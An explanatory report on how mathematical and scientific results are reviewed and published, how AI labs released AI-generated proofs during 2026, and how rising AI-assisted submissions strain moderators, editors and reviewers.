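# Releasing AI-generated research results: preprints, expert review and the load on the scientific literature

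## How research results reach the literature

Researchers follow a fairly fixed series of steps to add a result to the scientific literature. They write a paper, post it online, submit it to a journal or conference, answer other specialists' objections and, if an editor accepts the paper, publish it. Colleagues then use the result, teach it or ignore it. Volunteers do most of the checking. Terence Tao argues in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that the journals, prizes and hiring rules of mathematics took shape while proofs were scarce, and they may work badly once proofs are abundant.

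On October 6, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems, according to Hadari and Koberda's *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026). These manuscripts contain AI-generated results, which are proofs or findings whose central argument or analysis came from an AI system, regardless of who chose the problem or checked the answer.

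### From draft to textbook

Suppose two number theorists have proved a theorem and are drafting a thirty-page paper about it. Nobody else has seen the argument yet, so only they can check it. Drafting is also part of the research. Hadari and Koberda point out that authors make discoveries, change their definitions and run into new questions as they write.

When the draft is ready, researchers post it as a preprint, a paper made public before any journal or conference has reviewed it. Mathematicians mostly use arXiv, a free online server, and many get a daily alert about new papers in their area. Before a paper appears there, volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the field briefly check whether it is original research, in the right category and properly put together. They do not judge whether the theorem is true, and they send the authors no comments.

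Next the authors submit the paper to a journal, and independent specialists assess it for the journal in a process called peer review. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, by the sociologist Greiffenhagen (2024), describes this process in mathematics, using interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people at publishers, along with about a hundred referees' reports. Editors at the top journals first ask senior mathematicians for "quick opinions" on whether the result matters. A referee checks the proof only if those opinions are favorable. In a companion article, Greiffenhagen attributes this practice to rising submissions and the difficulty of checking proofs.

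Editors usually assign one referee because they think it wasteful to have two people repeat so much work. Interviewees said a review takes eight to ten hours on average, though some had spent fifty, and one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Even so, referees seldom read a proof line by line. They look for the outline of the argument and the few places where the difficulty must be, and they skim what looks routine. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from experience that the hard step would be there.

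Referees tend to find a gap, meaning a step they cannot follow, and only rarely an outright mistake. The authors then supply the missing detail or discover that they can't. Two referees spent a summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailing him questions every day. He could answer nearly all of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw that took him many more months to repair.

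A referee in a laboratory science wasn't present for the experiments and, short of visiting the lab, has to trust that the apparatus worked and that the data are what the authors say they are. Reviews outside mathematics are quicker, taking roughly two to six hours by most reports. Reviewers in the survey behind *Scientific sinkhole* reported spending a median of four hours on a first review and reviewing a median of six new manuscripts a year.

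Peer reviewers rarely receive a fee. Universities and research institutes pay for their time through salaries. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that reviewers across all fields wrote about 21.8 million reviews in 2020, which took 130 million hours. These figures are rough because they assume three reviews for every published article, two for every article rejected after review, and six hours for each review. The paper also estimates that editors reject 45 of every 100 submissions without consulting a reviewer, reject another 25 after review and accept 30.

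If the number theorists' paper passes peer review, the journal version typically comes out more than a year after the preprint. Mathematicians know that the published result may still be wrong, but one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". Some journals refuse any paper that relies on a result no journal has yet accepted.

Meanwhile the authors give seminars and conference talks, where colleagues can interrupt and ask why a step works. Much of the discussion between authors and readers at this stage has little to do with correctness. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) recalls the reviews of two of his papers. The argument was over whether to split one paper in two and whether to write the other in the language of probability or of differential equations, and nobody questioned the proofs.

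Mistakes that everyone misses at first usually come to light when someone tries to build on the result. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees watched a doctoral student present a finished thesis result, saw that it could not be true, and traced the error to a published paper the student had relied on. If nobody uses a paper, its mistakes can go unnoticed indefinitely. Some results end up in textbooks, after other mathematicians have restated them in their natural generality and found better proofs. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable.

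### What the author vouches for

All of this assumes that a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay and are hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, set out these expectations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (September 2026). Under the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, human authors keep full responsibility for the paper when they use automated tools.

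Refereeing relies on authors having checked their own work. Ten hours of a referee's time is a reasonable check on top of the authors' months of work, but it would be a poor one by itself. Referees also read established authors less closely than new PhDs, and one editor told Greiffenhagen that the process would break down if every paper got the strictest treatment. Another editor was impatient with young mathematicians who wait for a journal to accept their theorem before relying on it themselves: "if you're not willing to vouch for it, who else can?"

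Readers could usually tell when an author had not done the work. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe a "smell" that experienced mathematicians notice in a proof before checking any of its steps. People who lack a feel for the subject tend to write proofs with obvious flaws that put readers on guard. When a good author writes a proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows where the author struggled, and so where a reader should slow down.

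The labour required for rigorous proofs also had unplanned benefits. Mathematicians spent it on problems that their colleagues found interesting, and the literature grew slowly enough for the community to correct its sense of what mattered, as Klowden and Tao point out in a footnote. Journals could manage without a quota on submissions because papers were slow to write. Even so, Greiffenhagen's editors were already complaining of "too many papers, not enough referees", and according to *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), mathematicians were producing knowledge faster than they could profitably absorb it even before AI.

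### What AI changes

Someone with no grasp of a subject can now ask an AI system for a proof and get a correct one. In the second round of First Proof, an independent test using research problems whose solutions have never appeared online, expert referees passed at least one AI solution to seven of the ten problems. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars a problem, for models available to the public in May 2026. An online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have had no expert volunteer to vouch for them, and several of the people who submitted them have said they are unqualified to do so.

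A wrong proof that looks right takes even less effort to produce, since its author can skip the checking. AI-written mathematics has clean grammar, neat formatting and a confident tone whether or not the argument holds. In early 2026, Klowden and Tao gave the example of a polished text that treats all odd numbers as prime. Models have improved a great deal since then, but readers still can't use polish as a sign of a sound argument the way they once could.

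Computers can do part of the checking if a theorem and its proof are formalized, meaning translated into a language in which a program can verify every step. The most prominent of these languages is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created in 2013. Lean became widely known in 2021, when its users confirmed a complicated new proof that the mathematician Peter Scholze had asked them to check (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). Klowden and Tao estimate that formalizing a proof by hand takes five to ten times as long as writing it, but AI systems now do much of the translating. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

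The most extreme case so far dates from November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for a human to read. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A day later, the organizations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that their checks establish the theorem but don't explain the proof. Mathematicians now have public grounds for accepting the hypothesis, but they have yet to find out why the argument works and which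 of its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

### Slop, assistance and undigested proofs

Public debate tends to conflate careless or fraudulent AI text, sound work done with AI's help, and correct AI-generated results that no human has understood. For example, Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a remark from Alpöge's announcement that posting the written-out version would mean publishing unreadable "slop". The remark applies the usual word for junk to a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

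Careless or fraudulent text comes from people who submit a model's output without checking it, or who submit it knowing that it is false. It takes up the time of moderators, editors and referees, and it is hard for them to catch. Moderators do not test correctness, and referees skim passages that look routine, which a fluent model can make any passage do. Outside mathematics the problem is arguably worse, because reviewers who have to take the data on trust have fewer ways to detect an invented result.

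Sound AI-assisted work comes from authors who use a model and then check the results and take responsibility for them, as authors always have. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided proofs in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, holds that the authors are responsible for every statement, proof and reference, and that referees should not have to clean up unclear AI arguments or find basic gaps that the authors could have found. A paper like that takes a referee the same ten hours as any other, so such papers add strain only by increasing the number to review.

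Carefully checked AI-assisted work also attracts undeserved suspicion. In late September 2026, a journal asked either Hadari or Koberda for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. He came to suspect that a model had generated the whole paper. The disclosure at the end mentioned AI help but was too vague to show whether the author had checked every line or none. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues for a higher burden of proof on papers that report work produced by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, because their authors do substantially less work than other mathematicians and the refereeing system needs protection from a flood of papers. That seems fair to ask of someone who typed a prompt and forwarded the answer. It is harder to justify for an author who spent a month examining the argument in detail, and an editor may not be able to tell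 the two apart.

Correct results that are not yet well understood create a shortage of people who can explain them. A Lean certificate can spare a referee the search for errors, but an author who never understood the argument still cannot answer the referee's questions. The exchange that tested Wiles's proof would not have been possible with such an author. Tao argues that a result should not appear in print unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even after formal verification. Hadari and Koberda are less strict. They observe that an AI-generated paper and a human one could be identical word for word, and that a person may study a machine's proof deeply afterwards. In their view, though, such a paper no longer carries the presumption that its author understood it.

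Tao's rule looks right for journals, which exist largely to circulate understanding, but it would be a strange rule for deciding what the public may know. The Riemann hypothesis is true and other mathematicians can rely on it, so withholding the proof until someone could lecture on it would help nobody. AGMAI makes much the same distinction. When a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants it shared in the usual way, through a preprint, a journal and talks. When nobody does, it asks the AI company to release the result with much fuller documentation and to help pay for the work of understanding it.

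A remedy for one of these problems can fail to help with another or even make it worse. Requiring a Lean certificate would keep out most false theorems but would not reduce the backlog of theorems that mathematicians have yet to digest. Requiring a talk would expose authors who don't understand their own papers, but experts would have to spend many more hours listening. A cap on submissions, such as arXiv's limit of two new papers a month, slows down careless authors, but it equally delays a careful author who has three good papers ready.

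## How AI labs released mathematical results in 2026

Between May and December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced many mathematical results that their models had found. They mostly posted proofs on their own websites or on GitHub, a code-sharing service, instead of following the usual order of preprint, journal and talks. They changed the format almost every time.

### May: a proof with a companion paper

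On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and he conjectured that the same would happen with any arrangement. Mathematicians then wrote many papers on the problem but made little progress, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

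For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. It built them with algebraic number theory, which studies factorization in extensions of the whole numbers. Specialists were surprised that those ideas applied to a question about points in the plane. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

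Two OpenAI mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, gave the model the conjecture and asked whether Erdős was right. According to the newsletter Natural20, it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and calculation. The model generated the proof "in one shot", and people then helped improve the exposition. OpenAI published the proof, an abridged version of the model's reasoning, and figures on how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation.

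OpenAI also published a companion paper by outside mathematicians who had checked the argument. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that OpenAI had solicited this paper. The company also gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). Companies that choose which early readers to publish tend to collect praise, and OpenAI did, but the readers also had reservations. Thomas Bloom asked in the companion paper whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes". Several of the experts told Scientific American that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically much richer than a counterexample.

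Other mathematicians could use the result right away. By August, OpenAI had listed five papers that built on it, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two co-authors showing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers.

### July to September: Lean in place of outside readers

Anthropic's announcement in July involved much less preparation. During the World Cup final, Levent Alpöge tweeted that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding problem about maps defined by polynomials. The tweet had more than 39 million views by July 27. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, finds it notable that Alpöge chose a tweet over a preprint. A counterexample is probably better suited to a tweet than most results, since readers can in principle check it by direct calculation.

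In August, Anthropic took more care with a result about the Riemann zeta function, which Claude had found after being asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. According to Anthropic, two of its employees, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied the work, and a third, Eric Easley, worked with Claude to formalize it in Lean. The formal version passed Comparator, a standard tool for validating Lean proofs.

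The same month, OpenAI released ten results from an early version of its Astra model in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Some settled a question completely. The model constructed a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate. Mathematicians had not known whether any existed. It disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebraic objects built from them. It also found, in every dimension, the largest possible volume of a convex body whose center of mass is the only grid point inside it.

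Other results in the set improved known limits. The model proved new upper bounds on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space. It also showed that the closest vector problem is hard to solve even approximately. This problem, which concerns lattices, matters for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 each, at the prices it charged developers for its Sol model. This figure covers only the computation that led to the solutions. OpenAI described the ten as a selection and did not say how many other problems the model had tried, so the cost of searching for such results cannot be calculated from it.

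Staff used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The model then formalized each argument in Lean, and OpenAI added a narration of the model's thinking for every solution. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the Lean package's index, which listed twelve main results with the name of each formal statement, the file containing it and the axioms it relies on. Readers could check that the Lean code proved the intended theorems by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The index gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

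OpenAI's announcement did not name any outside mathematician who had read the proofs, though the company took responsibility for their correctness. A Lean certificate is stronger evidence of correctness than the opinion of a few early readers. But these ten results came without a companion paper, so other mathematicians had to work out which ideas were new and where else they might apply.

On September 8 OpenAI released a much larger proof in a similar form. An internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. The company published a 166-page paper and a Lean verification that had taken 17 hours. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize the same proof. He uses a rule of thumb of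 forty hours per page for an undergraduate textbook and assumes that a research paper takes twenty times as long per page. The factor of twenty is a guess, but even if it is ten times too high, the work would have taken one person more than six years full-time.

Two disputes followed. Readers who examined the Lean code worried that it verified a weaker statement than the one OpenAI had first published. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one, and that OpenAI denied the allegation.

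In September OpenAI also announced, before making the details public, that it had resolved more than 100 open problems. Without the details, mathematicians could not check the results or build on them, and anyone already working on one of the problems could not judge whether to continue.

### October: 722 manuscripts, then three results

OpenAI published the details on October 6 in a bulk release that mathematicians now call "The Drop". It posted 722 manuscripts to GitHub, sorted into 372 families of related results, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. Williams gives 706 results, while Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, gives 377. Much of the difference comes from whether one counts manuscripts or families.

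*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. The collection therefore took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours if a "result" is a family, or about 2,200 if it is a manuscript. Outsiders could not repeat the attempts because OpenAI had not released the model.

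The repository held more information about the process than the August release had, but less about each result. This time OpenAI published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, along with protocols for revising and citing the papers. A collection this large needs such protocols because authors who rely on a manuscript have to know which version they used. But OpenAI gave only ten summaries of the model's reasoning for the entire collection, whereas in August every solution had come with a narration.

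Lean coverage was also partial. OpenAI supplied formal versions of many of the proofs and promised to add more as it obtained them, but it warned in the repository's introductory file that some of the unformalized results might contain errors. Readers therefore could not assume that a Lean proof existed, as they could in August, and had to look up each result's verification status, a statement of what has been checked, by whom or by what program, and what has not.

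OpenAI had consulted AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, about how to present the release. In May, by contrast, outside mathematicians had read the proof itself. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI said it was still looking at alternatives to GitHub that the mathematical community would host. It promised better citations and exposition in future releases, and money for workshops and conferences on major AI-generated results.

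On October 26 it released just three results. The first was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle.

The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. Computer scientists had assumed that, for some fixed δ > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2^(δn) steps. They used this assumption to argue that many other problems are also hard, and those arguments now need another basis.

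In the third result, from physics, the model proved that certain quantum field theories exist in four dimensions. These include quantum chromodynamics, which describes the force that binds quarks together, and a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "raw research data" that specialists would have to turn into scientific understanding. Before the release, the company asked outside experts to act as shepherds, each organizing a group of specialists to understand and explain a new result. These experts advised a separate release strategy for each of the three:

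- **Local smoothing and Kakeya.** OpenAI published both the written proof and a Lean version. Its models had found the proof on October 18 and formalized it the next day, so the public had both eight days after the discovery.
- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** OpenAI put the model's manuscript in the GitHub repository that already held the October 6 papers.
- **Quantum field theory.** The physicists decided to hold back the AI-generated text and write up the result themselves.

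Under the third strategy, as after the September announcement, most physicists at first learned that a result existed but had no proof to read. This time, however, a group of specialists had the proof and was writing an account of it. Whether the account is worth the delay depends mainly on how long the specialists take to write it.

### November and December: code without a paper, papers without the code

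Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 and posted it on his personal website, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). He supplied 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page statement. *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026) reports that the result covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a larger family of functions. Alpöge held back the written-out version, which was more than 250,000 pages long, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

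The independent checks came only after the release and used several different programs. Williams points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs at once. Yates (2026) noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, on the day of the announcement, that experts also had to compare the formal statement with the hypothesis. That is much less work than reading the proof, because the hypothesis is short.

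Within hours, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced another proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had followed the older practice of sharing his work with other mathematicians first. He had done so months earlier and was still writing it up when Alpöge's announcement came. Mathematicians are still working through his 900-page draft. Alpöge's proof had a certificate within a day, but Masullo's readers can question him about any step and may well be the first to learn why the hypothesis is true.

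Google publicized its results less. On November 25, Google Research added six preprints, 274 pages in all, to a GitHub repository without a blog post or press release. According to *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026), Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on the company's Gemini 4 model, produced all six from the problem statements alone, with no mathematician involved.

Two of the papers concern splitting large whole numbers into primes, a problem whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption. In one, Cogentic gave a randomized algorithm and proved a limit on its running time of the same order as the limit that the best practical method was believed, but not proven, to meet. In the other, it gave an algorithm that uses no randomness and still runs in less than exponential time. Neither paper threatens encryption in practice. The constant in the first algorithm's running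 time is 105, compared with about 1.92 for the practical method. The work was the first advance of its kind in 34 years. The repository's front page carried a standard notice that it was not an official Google product.

On December 2 and 3, Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers on GitHub, of 191 and 70 pages. The longer one proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from 1984 about how unique factorization fails in larger number systems. For example, 6 breaks into primes only as 2 × 3 in the whole numbers, but if you also allow multiples of √−5, it equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) as well.

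Mathematicians measure this kind of failure with an object called the class group. For any odd prime ℓ, they can count the group's elements that return to the identity when combined with themselves ℓ times. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that this count averages exactly 2 across all imaginary quadratic fields, which are the number systems built from square roots of negative numbers. Davenport and Heilbronn had proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971. For ℓ = 5, nobody had shown even that the average was finite until DeepMind's agents proved that it is exactly 2. It follows from the shorter paper that a positive proportion of quadratic fields have a class group whose size is divisible by 3.

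Carlo Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, guided the work and was the only human collaborator. Two agent systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, worked out the arguments. Cogentic then formalized the main theorems in Lean, which checked them successfully without any added axioms, as 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports.

DeepMind did not publish the Lean code with the papers, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't rerun the computer check, which would be much faster than reading 261 pages of new argument. But any number theorist can download the papers and read them, so Faisal (2026) goes too far in concluding, in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, that nobody outside the company can check the work yet.

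| Release | What the public received | Checks | Outside experts beforehand | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 20, OpenAI: unit distances | Proof, companion paper, abridged reasoning | Outside mathematicians read the proof | Several, who also wrote the companion paper | First of the series |
| August, OpenAI: ten results | Manuscripts, Lean code, narrations | Lean for every result | None named | Lean replaced outside readers; OpenAI gave a cost |
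| September 8, OpenAI: Navier–Stokes | 166-page paper, Lean code | Lean, with a dispute over the exact statement | None named | One very large result |
| September, OpenAI: more than 100 problems | An announcement | Nothing for outsiders to check | None named | Announcement came before the details |
| October 6, OpenAI: 722 manuscripts | GitHub repository, ten reasoning summaries, revision and citation protocols | Lean for many results | AGMAI advised on the format | Bulk release; verification status varied by result |
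| October 26, OpenAI: three results | Proof and Lean code for one, a manuscript for another, no text for the third | Lean for the mathematics | Shepherds for each result | Experts advised on how to release each result |
| November 20, Alpöge and Claude: Riemann hypothesis | Four-page statement, 17 million lines of Lean | Several independent Lean checks the next day | None named | No readable proof |
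| November 25, Google Research: six papers | Preprints on GitHub | None reported | None named | No announcement, and no mathematician involved |
| December 2–3, Google DeepMind: two papers | Preprints on GitHub | Lean, with the code unpublished | Pagano, as collaborator | Readable papers, but no public Lean code |

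## What rising volume does to moderators, editors and reviewers

The manuscripts that AI companies posted on GitHub hardly appear in the submission counts of preprint servers and journals. Even if OpenAI had sent all 722 of its October manuscripts to arXiv, they would have made up less than 2% of that month's submissions. The load on moderators, editors and reviewers comes mostly from ordinary researchers, who are submitting far more papers than they did two years ago.

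### How fast submissions have grown

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year for eight years and then by about 40% a year for two. In September 2026 the server took in more than 1,300 papers a day, and its staff and volunteer moderators also had almost 9,000 support tickets to deal with that month. Some subjects grew much faster than others. Avasthi (2026), a scientist critical of arXiv's recent policies, notes that submissions to its AI category rose more than sixfold over the same two years.

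Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, even though it began limiting each author to two a month on October 1. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month is too little to tell. A cap of two also doesn't reduce submissions from large numbers of people who each submit one paper.

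Conferences have grown at least as quickly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 authors for its 2026 conference, about twice as many papers as the year before. The organizers tripled the committee overseeing reviews to 28,000 people, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The average member therefore had no more papers to handle, but the conference had to find almost 19,000 extra people. The 22,977 papers that went on to review each received at least two human reviews. At four hours per review, the median in the survey behind *Scientific sinkhole*, that comes to roughly 184,000 hours, or about ninety people working full-time for a year.

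Journals with no special connection to AI are also receiving more submissions. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), members of the AI task force at the management journal *Organization Science*, examined its submissions in *More Versus Better*. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The COVID-19 pandemic had produced a 20% rise. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about halfway through the earlier period, so the 42% figure may understate the change.

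### How much of the growth AI explains

Submissions were already rising before ChatGPT, so the totals alone don't show how many papers AI has added. To find out, Gartenberg and colleagues ran the abstracts of 6,957 submissions through Pangram, a program that scores how much of a text appears to be AI-written. Nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT scored as human-written. After its release, submissions with little or no AI writing fell, while those with more AI writing rose enough to offset that fall and account for the entire 42% increase in total submissions.

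These counts are not enough to support the task force's conclusion that AI use is the main cause of the increase. The AI group also grows when authors use ChatGPT to draft papers they would have submitted anyway, which moves those papers out of the human group without adding to the total.

A second comparison gives better evidence of a cause. Many business schools reward staff for publishing in a fixed list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools that had published markedly more in listed journals after a ranking based on the list appeared in 2005, and matched them with 48 that had not. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's submissions rose, relative to the second group's, by about one paper per school every ten months. Almost none of the extra papers were in the low-AI category. Leaving out schools in mainland China and Hong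 Kong reduced the difference by about a third. AI seems to add the most papers where authors already had a strong reason to write more, though past publishing patterns are a rough guide to a school's incentives.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated how individual authors' output changed after they began using AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), leaving out core AI research because it was growing quickly for other reasons. They built a detector by comparing the words in abstracts from before 2023 with the words in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first abstract the detector flagged, and compared adopters with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.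 Adoption was associated with a 36% increase in output on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a problem with dating adoption by an author's first flagged paper. Suppose a useless detector flags one paper in ten at random. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 10% chance of a flag that month, but an author who posts five has a 41% chance. The first flag therefore tends to fall in a busy month, while the months before it tend to be quiet because they have no flags. Output will appear to rise after "adoption" even if the author never used AI.

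Renault and colleagues got much the same rise when they assigned flags to papers at random, when they flagged neutral keywords, and when they used only data from before ChatGPT. In the version published in the journal PNAS, they also reproduced the rise in simulations where AI had no effect.

In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in August with several designs that avoid the timing problem. In one, they dated adoption in one year and measured output in another, and in a second they replaced adoption dates with the intensity of each author's AI use. They maintain that AI users' output still rises. That is plausible, but the original percentages are no longer a reliable estimate of the increase. Kusumegi and colleagues had said from the start that they had not established cause and effect, since ambitious authors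 may simply have taken up AI sooner. Their data stop in mid-2024, before models could do much of the research as well as the writing.

### Good papers and bad ones

At *Organization Science*, submissions with a lot of AI writing did badly. The figures below cover initial submissions made after ChatGPT's release, and the last column gives the share that received an invitation to revise and resubmit.

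| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The pattern is unlikely to be simple prejudice, because editors probably did not know which papers AI had written. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compare papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicts the decision. This is a weaker test, because only authors with several submissions can contribute to it. Still, it suggests that heavy AI use is common among authors whose papers would have done poorly anyway, and there is less evidence that it ruins otherwise good papers. Authors who used a moderate amount of AI, in the 15–30% band, did as well as those who used almost none.

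Some of the growth is worth having. Researchers who write in a second language used to spend time on English that their competitors could spend on research. ProMarket's *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output. We Should Embrace It* (2026) describes AI as a "universal polisher" that reduces this disadvantage, and as research capital open to people outside rich universities. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, up to 89% on bioRxiv. The increases for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries ranged from 24% to 46%. The timing problem affects all these figures, though it doesn't obviously explain why one group gained more than the other.

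At *Organization Science*, papers from teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries were rejected without review at a much higher rate, and using AI did not lower it. These teams can still publish more by submitting more. A team that writes twice as many papers and has the same fraction accepted will publish twice as much, and editors will have twice as many of its papers to read.

Avasthi objects to treating that as a reason to slow authors down. With AI tools and automated laboratories, a researcher can go from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi argues that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. On this view, the hours arXiv's volunteers can spare should not set the pace of science. That is a fair complaint, but editors still have no quicker way to tell careful authors from careless ones, and AI has made one of the old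 ways unreliable.

Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by checking whether preprints with more complex writing were more likely to be published later by a journal or conference. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI help, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" when "the underlying argument isn't quite there". Editors now have to follow the argument itself, which takes longer.

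### Formulaic health papers

Sometimes each paper looks acceptable on its own, and the problem is visible only when many are compared. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a large public dataset on the health of Americans that software can analyze easily. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examines papers that use NHANES to link a single predictor to a single disease. The study counted about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by October 9, as reported in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026).

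These papers mislead for two reasons. Most diseases have several interacting causes, so an analysis of one factor at a time leaves out much of what matters. And someone who tests enough pairs of predictors and diseases will find links that aren't there. For example, 100 predictors and 20 diseases make 2,000 pairs. Even if no predictor were connected to any disease, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would produce about 100 positive findings, each of which could become a paper. Researchers can correct for this only if they count all the tests they ran, and a reviewer who sees one paper can't know about the other 1,999 tests.

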